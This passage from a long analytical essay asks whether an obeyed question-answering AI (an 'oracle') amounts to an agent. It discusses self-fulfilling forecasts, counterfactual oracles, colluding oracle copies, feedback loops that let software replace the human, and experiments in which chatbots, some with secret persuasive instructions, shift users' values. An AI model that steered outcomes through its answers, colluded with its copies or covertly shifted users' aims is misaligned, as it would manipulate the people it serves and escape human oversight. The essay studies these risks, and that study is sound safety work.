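Hudson proposes using two forecasters and rewarding each for its own accuracy score minus the other's. Steering the user toward a more predictable action would raise both accuracy scores equally, so neither forecaster would gain. If both know the true probabilities, the user takes the best action in every equilibrium. Hudson also tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without competition, the models became more accurate about whichever action the user took but less accurate about the actions overall, and the user's results stopped improving. With competition, both accuracy and the user's results kept improving. This is encouraging, but in the simulation one network effectively competed against itself, and the theory doesn't yet cover forecasters with different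 information.

### An oracle that earns rewards only for unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried to remove the incentive altogether. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. Someone asks about a quantity that an automatic system can measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle produces an answer, which nobody reads yet.
3. With a small probability, a random event hides the answer from everyone for good.
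4. If the event doesn't happen, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer.
5. If it does happen, the automatic system waits for the outcome, compares it with the hidden answer and pays a reward for accuracy.

The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where o is the answer, F is the quantity it predicts and S is the accuracy score. The indicator I is 1 if the answer went unread and 0 otherwise. Whenever people read the answer, I is 0 and the reward is zero whatever happens next. The newspaper's oracle would gain nothing by starting a bank run, since it earns no reward when depositors have seen its forecast. It scores best by answering

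o = E(F | unread)

which is the expected value of F in cases where nobody reads the answer. For the company with an undisturbed profit of 6, the answer is 6. The argument depends on the automatic system being impossible to manipulate.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way on 26 fictional companies with undisturbed profits from 25 down to 0. The network learned only from the unread forecasts. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. Under the profit rule, once the network has learned the undisturbed profits, a company whose forecast people read earns 1.3 times the forecast. The forecast for the largest company is therefore 7.5 too low.

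If the oracle publishes all 26 forecasts, every profit rises by the same 30 percent, so an investor who only wants to know which companies will do best still gets the right order. But anyone who needs the actual profits gets the wrong figures. Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that a counterfactual answer describes "the wrong world", because people who ask a question already know that they will read the answer.

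The objection is especially serious for an oracle whose answers people carry out. A counterfactual oracle can learn whether a treatment works only if somebody tries the treatment in the cases where its answer goes unread. A person can't carry out a plan that nobody has read, so the oracle couldn't be rewarded for good plans. An automatic system could carry out the unread plans, but that system would be an actuator, which the designers were trying to avoid.

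Removing an oracle's incentive to influence events also does not remove its influence. Suppose the newspaper's bank is weaker than it looks and would fail with probability 60 percent if no forecast appeared. A counterfactual oracle honestly answers 60 percent. Depositors read this and withdraw their money, which raises the probability of failure to 99 percent. The oracle gained nothing from the run and did not aim to cause it, but the depositors would have been better off without the forecast.

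### One correct probability for each question

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a similar safeguard for Scientist AI. Users could ask what would happen in a world where the system doesn't exist or has no effect on anything else. An election forecast made on that assumption couldn't account for its own effect on voters. This doesn't require hidden answers or special rewards, because the assumption is part of the question. But it has the same drawback, since voters may still read the forecast and change their minds. The assumption must also be compatible with what the system knows. If it has probability zero given the data, the probability of anything else given the assumption is undefined, so no answer would be better than another.

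Their other reply was that training has a single best solution, so each question has one correct probability and the system has nothing to choose. The newspaper's bank looks like a counterexample, because it has two accurate forecasts. The 2026 safety case by Bengio and colleagues avoids this by treating the published forecast as an intervention, meaning something set from outside. The Predictor is then asked how likely failure would be if the newspaper published a particular number:

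| Published forecast of failure | Chance that the bank fails |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 30 percent | 10 percent |
| 60 percent | 99 percent |
| 99 percent | 99 percent |

Each row has one correct answer, so the reply succeeds for the Predictor. But something still has to decide which forecast to publish. Bengio and colleagues have the surrounding code choose among the fixed points by explicit criteria that people can audit. If there is no fixed point, the code can publish the forecast that comes closest to being one. For this bank, a safety criterion would presumably select 10 percent.

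Ten percent is surely the right forecast to publish, and a rule that people can read is much better than an accuracy score that implicitly favors the failure. But the code would select that forecast because of what happens when people read it, so the answer is both true and chosen for its effects. The complete system acts as an agent at this step, though a very limited one, since it can choose only among forecasts that would come true.

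Heitzig wants to remove even the oracle's choice among several self-consistent answers. In one example, a startup's chance of success becomes 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 if the oracle announces that number to its investors. Heitzig argues that influence is the whole point of asking an oracle and that the danger lies in letting it choose which answer to give. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a set of values determined by a fixed procedure. The procedure starts with the value that would result if the oracle gave no answer. It adds the value that would result if people heard that first value, then the values that would result if they heard any combination of those found so far, and continues until no new values appear.

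If the newspaper's bank has a 10 percent chance of failing when no forecast is published, the procedure stops immediately at 10 percent. For the shakier bank, it gives 60 and 99 percent, so readers can see that the forecast itself could be dangerous. For the company, the values rise from 6 toward 10.5, and a version of the procedure that reports ranges would give every value in between.

The procedure can miss fixed points far from where it starts. Heitzig offers a variant whose range includes them all, but for the newspaper's bank that range would run from 10 to 99 percent, which is accurate but too wide to help a depositor much. A range also gives an obedient user no single number to act on, so the user has to use some judgment again.

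### Copies and rival theories

In a comment on the 2025 proposal, Raymond D objected that counterfactual questions fail if AI systems collude. Armstrong and O'Rourke had warned of a related problem. If people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle may predict a world in which they read the second oracle's answer.

Suppose every newspaper in a city runs its own copy of a counterfactual oracle. When one copy's answer goes unread, depositors still read the others. If the others answer 99 percent, the bank will probably fail, so the unread copy also scores best by answering 99 percent. If they answer 10 percent, it scores best with 10 percent. Both answers are therefore fixed points again, even if the copies exchange no messages. Copies that model one another as identical could settle on 99 percent, where all of them score better.

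The question could instead ask what would happen if nobody read any copy's answer, but whoever writes it must then know about every system whose answers might matter, including those of other developers. Scientist AI's training would at least give its copies no reason to prefer the more predictable outcome. But each copy's correct answer could still depend on what the others publish, even if none of them has a goal. Bengio and colleagues state their 2026 guarantee for a single Predictor and leave interacting ones to future work. Hudson's competition would help in one respect, because two forecasters can't both gain by colluding if one's gain is the other's loss and their only goal is to score well.

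Raymond D's other objection, that several world models might fit the data, applies to the bank too. Suppose two theories explain a city's records equally well. On one, depositors ignore newspapers, and the bank has a 10 percent chance of failing whatever the forecast. On the other, they panic at any forecast of 50 percent or more, and failure becomes 99 percent likely. A system free to use either theory could answer 10 or 99 percent when asked what a published forecast of 60 percent would do, and the records couldn't show that it had chosen. With equal weights, Scientist AI's average over the theories is

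0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 99 = 54.5 percent

which leaves nothing to choose. If the theory that depositors ignore newspapers had a weight of 0.8, the answer would be 27.8 percent. So the correct probability is unique only once somebody has fixed the weights that the theories start with. Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could rig these weights or the data to steer people toward harm, and their safety argument assumes that nobody has.

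The bank in the newspaper example also doesn't fit the safety case's assumption that serious harm takes many coordinated errors or very large ones. If the bank's chance of failing without the forecast is 49 percent and the Predictor reports 51, an error of two points starts the run. The harm check could still block the forecast, but only if the designers have listed bank failures among the harms and the check accurately predicts how depositors will react.

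## What changes when the person reports back and asks again

People who use a question-answering system for practical work usually go back to it, unlike a newspaper that publishes an oracle's forecast once. They try the advice, describe what happened and ask what to do next. This creates a feedback loop, in which the results of acting on one answer become part of the next question.

Suppose an employee has to restore a crashed server by typing commands. The employee could ask an oracle once for complete instructions and carry them out. Or the employee could ask for only the first command, type it, and then ask for the next, each time copying the whole exchange and the server's latest response into the question. The employee is equally obedient in both cases, but in the second also observes the server for the oracle and supplies its memory.

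The oracle needs no memory of its own if the user reports everything. In the proof that an obeyed oracle can match an agent, the policy takes the whole history as its input, and the user's reports supply that history.

Instructions given all at once could match reporting back and asking again only by covering every case in advance. If each command can either work or fail, and the right next command depends on everything that has happened so far, a complete plan for 20 commands needs 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 entries. An employee who reports back after each command needs only 20 answers, because the oracle doesn't have to address cases that don't occur.

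### Twenty steps with and without reports

Now suppose the plan is a simple list of 20 steps and the employee carries out each one correctly 95 percent of the time. If nobody notices the mistakes, the chance that the whole plan succeeds is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If the employee reports each failure and can retry the step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail. That has a probability of 0.05² = 0.0025, so the chance of completing the plan is

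(1 − 0.0025)²⁰ ≈ 0.95

On average, the employee makes only about one extra attempt in the whole job, and is no more skilled than before. Reports can also make up for mistakes in the oracle's advice, so a mediocre oracle can be effective if its user keeps reporting back.

The calculation assumes that failures are visible, that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, and that a failure does no lasting damage. Wang (2026), in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, drops the last assumption. At each stage, an attempt makes progress with probability p, puts the goal permanently out of reach with probability r, or does neither, in which case the user can try again. With L stages and no limit on retries, the chance of success is

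(p / (p + r))^L

Suppose one in five of the employee's mistakes is irreversible, such as overwriting the only backup. Then p is 0.95, r is 0.01 and the chance of success is (0.95 / 0.96)²⁰, or about 81 percent. If every mistake is irreversible, the chance falls back to 36 percent. So reporting back helps a great deal with tasks where mistakes can be undone, but hardly at all where the first serious mistake is irreversible.

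### A memory that the user carries

The 2025 design for Scientist AI rules out memory between questions. Bengio and colleagues use a "fresh instance" for each query. Its output depends only on that query, so asking the same question twice gives the same result. They reason that an agent typically has a persistent internal state, which stores its goals and situation and changes with new observations, and that hidden goals could develop in that state. The 2026 safety case by Bengio and colleagues keeps the rule and defines the Predictor as a function with no writable memory that lasts between queries.

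Bengio and colleagues also write in the 2025 paper that, to convert Scientist AI into an agent, one could "feed the AI's own outputs and new observations back into the next query". They want to avoid this, at least when people use the system in a purely non-agentic way.

The employee with the crashed server reports back by hand, writing that the last command produced a certain error and asking what to type now. That message contains an earlier output, a new observation and a request for an action. People often send messages like this to chat models without thinking they are building anything.

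With Scientist AI, though, the employee would do more of the work, because the Predictor returns probabilities, not commands. The employee would ask how likely restarting the database is to help, then how likely replacing a disk is to help, and choose the more promising option. Ten candidate commands at each of 20 steps would require 200 questions. Few people would have the patience to ask them all, but a short script could do it.

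*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that two restrictions might make a public version safe. Users could ask only factual questions, and they couldn't ask how agents would behave, for example what an expert chemist would do in their position. These rules would stop the employee from asking what a good engineer would type next, but apparently not from asking the 200 questions about which command would work. The paper also says that the system has no drive to resolve uncertainty by intervening in the world, and that users have no way to give it one. That may well be true of the program, but the employee already wants the server to work and will intervene anyway.

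The rule against memory is still useful in a feedback loop. If the only record is a text that the employee carries from one question to the next, the employee can read, correct or discard it. A plan the program formed while answering the third question could affect the fourth answer only if the program could recover it from that text. Bengio and colleagues worry about this possibility, since a hidden agent might work out its situation from the wording of a question. They suggest leaving references to the AI out of the questions where possible. That is awkward in a long exchange made up largely of the AI's own answers, though a careful user could list the commands without mentioning where they came from.

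Reporting back also affects the result of the adaptation test. Suppose somebody has swapped the labels on the server's two disks. The oracle recommends opening disk A, and the wrong files appear. If the employee reports this, the oracle then recommends opening disk B. The oracle hasn't changed and would still answer the original question the same way. But the employee and the oracle together have adapted to an action that had the opposite of its usual effect, much as the mouse did on the ice. This adaptation requires no training on the results of answers, so the rule of consequence-invariance doesn't prevent it.

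### What chat products with memory add

In an ordinary chat product, the language model also keeps nothing between messages. The surrounding software sends it the conversation so far with each new message, so the user doesn't have to copy it in. Products such as ChatGPT have added memory features that save information from earlier conversations and insert it into later ones. If the employee came back a month later with a new problem, the model would receive notes about the old one.

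Wang's model suggests that such memory mainly reduces the amount of processing the loop requires. A memoryless oracle can do the same work if the caller keeps a record and resends it each time. If each of the employee's 20 reports is 100 words long, a system that retains them processes 2,000 words, while one that needs the whole record every time processes 100 + 200 + … + 2,000 = 21,000 words. Wang proved that, for tasks where each step depends on everything before it, the ratio between these totals grows in proportion to the number of steps. The ratio is smaller if reusing retained information also requires processing.

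The difference is larger for real people, because they forget to mention things and get tired of copying. They also lose some control when software inserts the notes. The same question can now get different answers, and a user who doesn't know which notes the software inserted can't easily tell why. Closing the conversation also no longer erases the record.

### Agents by accident

In the discussion of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, Raymond D worried that a consistent path from answers to effects in the world could create an agent by accident, even without feedback. The commenter who had described the spectrum of training methods was less worried. They agreed that a feedback loop could in principle make an oracle as dangerous as a long period of reinforcement learning could, but thought that having "the choice not to" build the loop makes the situation importantly different from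 one where training has already produced a powerful agent.

The employee's 20 commands are a consistent path of the kind Raymond D had in mind. Even without reports, they push the server toward a particular state, and they succeed about a third of the time. That is weak agency at best, since a single swapped label defeats it. Reports make the arrangement far more capable, but the employee has to decide to send each one. So the example mostly favors the commenter, as long as a person has to keep reporting back and asking again.

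Raymond D also argued that a sufficiently powerful system, even one with no memory, is likely to form hypotheses about itself, and that "the equivalent of persistent goals" can arise wherever its model of the world doesn't match reality. This can happen without hidden goals or even inaccurate predictions.

Feedback makes the user and the oracle better at whatever the user measures, but it can make everything else worse. Suppose a farmer asks an oracle every year how much fertilizer will give the best harvest, and reports each harvest back. The oracle's harvest forecasts are always accurate, but its model leaves out the river that the fertilizer drains into. As the soil wears out, each recommendation is 3 percent higher than the last, so after 20 increases the farmer is using about 1.8 times as much fertilizer as at the start (1.03²⁰). Every fresh instance leaves out the river, so the recommendations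 keep adding to the runoff even though no instance remembers the earlier ones. The farmer's reports don't correct this because they only mention the harvest.

The choice not to build a loop is also less reassuring when it belongs to many people. If each of 500 firms has an independent 1 percent chance of connecting the oracle to software that carries out its commands, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. The developer could be careful and still have no control over what those firms do.

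Suppose the employee gets tired of copying error messages and asks the model for a script to do it. A correct script would create a feedback loop. It would save typing, but once it was running, nobody would have to choose to send the next report. This could happen even with the system in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, where a developer feels safe because the system is only a text-predicting model that answers questions and has no reason to go out and do harm.

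### When software takes over the person's part

Such a script can be short. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) sets out the standard agent loop in a few lines of code. Software gathers the context, the model picks the next action, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the record. The employee was doing the software's part by hand. The task ends when the model responds without naming another action. Coding agents, which write and run programs, use the same loop.

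Engineers sometimes use the word "agentic" for systems that rely on people to act. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts user messages among the observations an agentic system can receive. In the book's main example, the system recommends and a human caregiver acts. The book describes this arrangement as a deliberate safety choice and recommends it as the default for high-stakes uses.

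An oracle that relies on a person is much slower than a system that acts directly. Suppose the oracle takes one minute to answer and the employee takes five minutes to type the command and report the result. Twenty steps then take two hours. If software does the employee's part in five seconds, the same steps take less than 22 minutes.

The difference in scale is less clear. One employee can look after only one server at a time, while a company can run thousands of copies of an agent, but an oracle can have millions of users. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, describes drivers who follow route planners as "appendages" of the software. A planner can make traffic worse for everyone by sending each driver along the route that looks best for that driver. Live navigation also collects drivers' positions automatically, so the planner's feedback loop can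 be very large even though people do all the driving.

A software agent can also keep trying all night, whereas the employee will eventually stop. Wang points out that the caller of an agentic system may see only its final response. An employee who relays every message has the chance to read each one.

What happens when the person does nothing probably matters most for safety. If the employee walks away, the repair stops at the current step, unless an earlier command started something that runs by itself. An agent continues until it finishes, fails or is stopped by somebody who has noticed that something is wrong. An obeyed oracle has an advantage here even if the employee never questions a command, because the employee has to act for the work to continue.

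### Pressure to remove the person

Gwern argues that this advantage won't last, because people who mainly add delay tend to lose their place in the process. The argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one part of a process takes a share h of the total time, speeding up all the other parts can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half of the delay. Improving the program can at most double the speed of the whole process.

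The employee accounts for five of every six minutes, so even an instant oracle would make the repair only 1.2 times as fast. Replacing the employee with software cuts each step from 360 seconds to 65, making the repair about 5.5 times as fast. If the oracle answers in one second, the same replacement cuts each step from 301 seconds to 6, making the repair about 50 times as fast. So the faster the oracle gets, the larger the speedup the firm gives up by keeping the employee.

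People can also go from helping to getting in the way. Gwern describes this shift in advanced chess, where human players compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mostly picked from several moves the program suggested, and their choices still helped win games. From about 2007, human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided who won. Players now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game.

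Gwern also argues that agents will give better answers as well as faster results. An agent can always choose to only communicate, so given enough data it should be at least as good as a system that can do nothing else. It can do better by choosing which information to look for. This helps explain why developers let chat models search the web and run code even when a user only wants a question answered.

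Software development has largely gone the way Gwern expected. A few years ago, a programmer who used a chat model would paste its code into a file, run it and paste the error message back. In 2026, coding agents do all of this themselves. Fornasiere and colleagues warn that the mistakes of coding agents and autonomous cars already "outpace verification", as one would expect if human checking was the slowest part of the process. Driving has changed more slowly. Driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, but most people who use a route planner still drive themselves.

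The evidence from jobs like the employee's is more mixed. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) argues that attempts to fully automate the work of staff who keep computer systems running are prone to fail. It presents software that finds gaps in the written procedures and asks a human operator for the missing knowledge. The operator directs what the software learns and remains accountable for the results.

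This is a good reason to doubt that people will disappear from such work soon, but it doesn't contradict Gwern, because this operator contributes much more than delay. Gwern also accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters can slow or stop the adoption of agents. A perfectly obedient user is easier to replace than the operator, because they have given up the judgment that would make a person worth waiting for. An obeyed oracle is therefore likely to be a step toward an agent where software can type the commands. The employee will probably keep the job longer if it includes physical work, such as pulling failed disks out of the rack.

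## Whether the goals still come from the person

The employee with the crashed server did little that a script couldn't do, except want the server to work. The oracle supplied commands, and it would have supplied other commands just as readily to somebody who wanted to wipe the disks. This suggests a reply to the argument that an obeyed oracle is an agent:

1. The person chooses the question and the end it serves.
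2. The oracle supplies only information about means to that end.
3. Whoever supplies the end is the agent.
4. So the agent is the person and not the oracle.

According to this reply, the user is an actuator but is not carrying out the oracle's goals, because the oracle has none.

### The case for calling it a tool

In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) defends this view against the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had said on television that AI is an agent rather than a tool because it makes decisions and invents ideas by itself. Margaryan thinks an agent acts with forethought and intention, and monitors and reflects on its own conduct. Machines currently can't do this, so the person is the only agent involved, and the outcome is "driven by the person's own goals and purposes". Margaryan also rejects the milder idea that people and AI collaborate,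 because collaborators need comparable capacities for intention and responsibility.

This view rightly holds the person responsible. A landlord who asks a program which tenants to evict, and then evicts them, can't blame the program. But the claim about forethought is hard to defend for coding agents, which plan a task, try a step and revise the plan. It is more plausible for something like LawZero's Predictor, which only returns probabilities.

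Much of the essay is also about how people ought to use AI rather than how they do. Margaryan warns that people could become dependent on these tools and on the logic built into them. The essay also cites a 1960 paper by the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, who expected people to set the goals, form the hypotheses, determine the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work. An obedient user no longer evaluates the results. They may still set the goal, but it is less clear that they determine the criteria.

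Defenders can add that a very capable program doesn't need goals to be dangerous. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, had no goals of its own. People chose the target and planned the attack. An oracle with no goals that could find a way into any computer system would likewise be extremely dangerous in the hands of a government that wanted to control its neighbors. On this argument, capable AI that isn't an agent is dangerous mainly because of human malice or institutional failure, so the remedies are laws, restrictions on access and monitoring of users. Karnofsky had much the same worry in 2011.

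The argument works well for malice, where somebody clearly supplies the goal, but less well for institutional failure. Suppose a city's housing office, police and schools all follow a program's recommendations, and each assumes that one of the others has approved the program's criteria. The program could do a lot of harm pursuing a goal that nobody in the city chose. In that case, asking who supplied the goal can't identify the agent.

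### Architects, lawyers and borrowed goals

Someone can be an agent while pursuing a goal that another person supplied. An architect hired to design a house for a family of five adapts the plan to meet the client's goal. If the planning office rejects a third storey, the architect extends the ground floor, and if steel becomes too expensive, the architect designs a timber frame. A lawyer whose client wants to keep a flat likewise picks arguments for their effect on the judge. Both would easily pass the adaptation test, and nobody doubts that they are agents. In law and economics, "agent" is the standard word for someone who acts on another person's behalf.

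The employee with the crashed server was probably repairing it because a manager had asked. The premise that whoever supplies the goal is the agent therefore makes the manager the agent and not the employee, even though the defenders themselves treat the employee as the agent. If the manager was responding to customers' complaints, the premise rules out the manager too.

The origin of a goal doesn't decide whether a system pursues it. The planning program Karnofsky sketched works out what the user wants and then searches for the action that best achieves it, much as an architect works from a client's brief. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky described such plans as serving "locally absorbed utility functions", meaning goals the program takes from a user for the job at hand. He contrasted this with an AI that carries out its own plans for broader goals.

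A defender could answer that the architect is an agent for other reasons. Architects want their fees, care about their reputations and can turn down a job, so a client's goal becomes theirs only when they accept it, whereas an oracle doesn't accept anything. This difference is real, but it changes the premise from who had the goal first to whether the system has taken it up. A book of building regulations also gives information about means, and it clearly hasn't taken up the client's goal. To find out whether a program is more like the book or the architect, one has to know whether its answers are selected for their truth or for the outcomes they produce.

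Where the goal comes from still matters for safety, because one of the main dangers of an agent is that it pursues goals nobody chose. A client's brief for a house is limited, ends when the house is finished, and can be withdrawn. But an expert working toward someone else's goal still has a lot of power. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with the chat model Claude, gives the example of a doctor, who controls access to prescription drugs and also shapes the patient's understanding of their own health. The goal of getting well is the patient's, but the doctor could still lead them away from what they would consider their best interests. Medicine addresses this through ethical training and a strong principle of patient autonomy, while people who rely on an oracle have to hope that its developers found an equivalent.

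### How do I get well?

The premise that the oracle supplies only information about means assumes that the end is already complete when the person asks. Usually it isn't. Suppose a roofer with a damaged disc in the spine asks an oracle, "How do I get well?" Two treatments are available, with these invented results:

| | Operation | Exercise program |
|---|---|---|
| Free of pain within two years | 80 percent | 80 percent |
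| Typical time to recover | 2 months | 14 months |
| Able to return to roofing | 30 percent | 75 percent |

"Have the operation" and "do the exercises" both answer the question and offer the same chance of getting well, but they lead to different lives. After the operation, the roofer will probably be out of pain by spring but will have to sell the business and retrain for lighter work. With the exercises, the roofer faces more than a year of pain and little income, and will then probably go back to the old trade.

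An oracle that recommends one treatment needs some way to break the tie. Suppose it scores each treatment by

score = percentage able to return to roofing − w × months to recover

where w is how many percentage points of the chance of returning to roofing are worth giving up to recover one month sooner. The exercises win if

75 − 14w > 30 − 2w

which means that w is less than 3.75. If w is 2, the roofer stays in the trade, and if it is 5, the roofer leaves it. The roofer never mentioned w and may never have thought about it. Somebody or something else chose it, and an obedient roofer will live with the choice for decades.

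A real program needn't contain a number like w. Approval training, in which developers train a model to give answers that human judges rate highly, could have the same effect if the judges like quick solutions. So could training text that discusses operations more often than exercises, or a search method that finds operations first. Any of these could happen without the program having a goal of getting the roofer to change careers.

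Choosing answers for accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because each treatment does offer an 80 percent chance of getting well. A better solution is for the oracle to show the roofer the whole table, or to ask what matters most before it answers, as a good doctor would. But somebody still has to choose the rows. This table leaves out the cost, the risk of a second operation and what a year without work would do to the roofer's family, and any of these could change the decision. The table also contains no instruction for an obedient user to follow, so the roofer has to decide which row matters most, and that decision supplies the missing part of the goal. This is what the defenders want, but it works because the roofer is no longer simply obeying.

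A program can also change people's preferences by how it frames accurate information. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people discussed US defense spending with chatbots that all used the same accurate facts. Some chatbots framed the facts in terms of pacifist values and others in terms of fiscal conservatism. A single conversation shifted people's views on how much the country should spend. The framing tended to backfire when it clashed with a person's values, so the study isn't evidence that a program can talk people into anything.

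### People who ask what to want

The roofer at least knew that the goal was to get well. People also ask chat models what they should want, whether they are in the right, and whether to leave a partner. If the model's answer supplies the goal, then the goal doesn't come from the person.

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for such conversations in a sample of 1.5 million from Claude.ai, the company's consumer chat website, dated 12 to 19 December 2025. One version of Claude first filtered out conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as most coding help. A stronger version then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several kinds of what the study calls "disempowerment potential". On a test set, over 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's.

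Two of these kinds matter here. In one, users hand over value judgments, and in the other they hand over decisions or actions that depend on their values. Anthropic's own summary illustrates the difference with a person who is deciding whether to quit a job. If talking to Claude leads them to give more weight to pay and titles than to the creative work they actually care about, it has distorted a value judgment. If they send a cover letter that Claude wrote and that leaves out their real motives, it has distorted an action. The summary gives these approximate rates:

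| What users hand over | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Decisions and actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases include occasionally asking for Claude's opinion on a question of values. In severe cases, users systematically leave moral judgments to Claude or let it make many of their decisions. Severe cases are rare, but at the rate for value judgments, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 of them daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind, including distorted beliefs, appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

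Some of these users resemble the obedient user in the argument. They asked what to say to a romantic interest, apparently sent Claude's words unchanged, and came back for the next message. A few later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". About 1 in 5,600 conversations contained signs that a user had acted in a way that didn't fit their values. Sharma and colleagues found no such signs for value judgments, but they could see only one conversation at a time, and a person whose values have shifted may not notice or mention it. The study mostly measures the potential for harm, and only among users of one product.

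Anthropic stresses that the users weren't passive. They asked Claude for verdicts and scripts, and Claude provided them. A defender could argue that the users therefore still supplied the goal, which was to do whatever Claude thought best, but by that standard an army volunteer supplies the goal of every order he is later given. The argument would apply to anyone who ever agreed to obey, so it wouldn't help us determine who is choosing the goals.

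The model is also under little pressure to return the question to the user. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Approval fell below average only where users seemed to have acted against their values or judgment. Sharma and colleagues also tested the kind of model that developers use to score answers during training. On 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers, its scores neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers much.

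### Whether advice changes people's aims

These conversations can't show whether Claude changed what anyone wanted, because nobody knows what the users would have wanted without it. Finding out requires an experiment. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes the current one. Three-quarters of the participants first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models were instructed to help participants think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The rest of the participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

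Participants who talked with a model then gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than those who read instead, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a scale based on ratings from 1 to 6. Most of the change came from values such as achievement. All three models had this effect, and how much participants liked the model didn't predict it. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which involved no AI. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so some of the effect may come from the extra time to think.

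A shift in a person's values could matter even if it disappears by the next task, because an obedient user acts as soon as the answer arrives and could accept a job before the shift fades. But Rahman and colleagues didn't measure whether participants' recommendations changed direction, so it is still a guess that such a shift changes decisions.

The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale and then discuss them with chatbots. One chatbot had secret instructions to change their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings didn't change significantly after conversations with the neutral chatbot, and people found both chatbots equally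 convincing. The persuasive chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

The best evidence for the defenders is an experiment by Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, which gave participants a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would donate to a malaria charity. On average, people donated £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences were too small to distinguish from chance, even though people rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

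When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how to split the money, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. In conversation, when it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' average. It had moved toward the users rather than the other way around. This fits the reply well, although testing a model that mostly agrees with people doesn't show much about whether a less agreeable one could change their aims.

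People also seem to resist goals that a program writes for them. In *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026), 470 adults wrote about their past year, then either wrote three personal goals or received three that a model had drawn from what they wrote. The model's goals were clearer and more specific, but people felt much less ownership of them. Two weeks later, 73 percent of those who wrote their own goals had acted on at least two, compared with 47 percent of those given the model's. Still, nearly half of the second group had acted on at least two goals that a program had chosen and worded.

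It can also be hard to tell whether a program has changed an aim or uncovered one. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, asked employed adults to set three career goals. Of the goals set by people who first talked to an AI career coach, 40 percent had nothing to do with careers, compared with 13 percent for people with no help and 11 percent for those who filled in a questionnaire. The coach had instructions to follow whatever the user considered most important. It may have let people admit that they cared more about their health or families than about promotion, or a friendly conversation may have given them aims they wouldn't otherwise have had. Schimpf and colleagues prefer the first explanation, but this part of their analysis was exploratory and can't rule out the second.

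### When the reply holds

Suppose the roofer asks instead, "Which treatment gives me the better chance of being able to work on roofs again within two years?" The roofer has now stated the goal, and the question has one correct answer, the exercise program. If the oracle selects its answer for truth, it doesn't have to supply any part of the goal. The roofer and the oracle may together count as an agent, but the goal is the roofer's, and the oracle contributes about as much to it as a good medical reference book would. The reply that the goals still come from the person is therefore correct in this case, even if the roofer follows the answer without questioning it.

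The fact that the goal comes from the person doesn't necessarily make the arrangement safe, because the goal may be a bad one. A poisoner, for example, can ask a definite question with a clear end in mind, and a truthful answer would help.

If the oracle selects its answers for their outcomes, it may answer even a definite question with a frightening falsehood. Some people can't state their goal, because they are asking in order to find out what they want. The reply can also hold at the start of a conversation and fail later. The roofer might begin with the question about roofs, go on to ask whether roofing is worth all that pain, and finally ask what a person in this position ought to care about. Each question follows from the last answer, and the roofer never decides to hand over the choice of a career.

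One precaution is to write down the goal before opening the program, much as Rahman and colleagues measured people's values before and after the conversation. If the roofer wrote "get back on the roof" and now wants a desk job, there may be a good reason, such as learning that the spine won't take another ten years of lifting. If the roofer can't give such a reason, the new goal may have come from the conversation.

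## Whether human judgment screens out bad answers

Defenders of oracles often argue that people do not have to act on the answers they get. Even a roofer who knows exactly what to ask can get a bad answer, but the roofer can decide that it is foolish and do something else. A steering motor, by contrast, turns the wheel whatever the command. They conclude that a person who can refuse is judging the oracle's answers rather than serving as its actuator, so an oracle that works through people can do only what they let it do.

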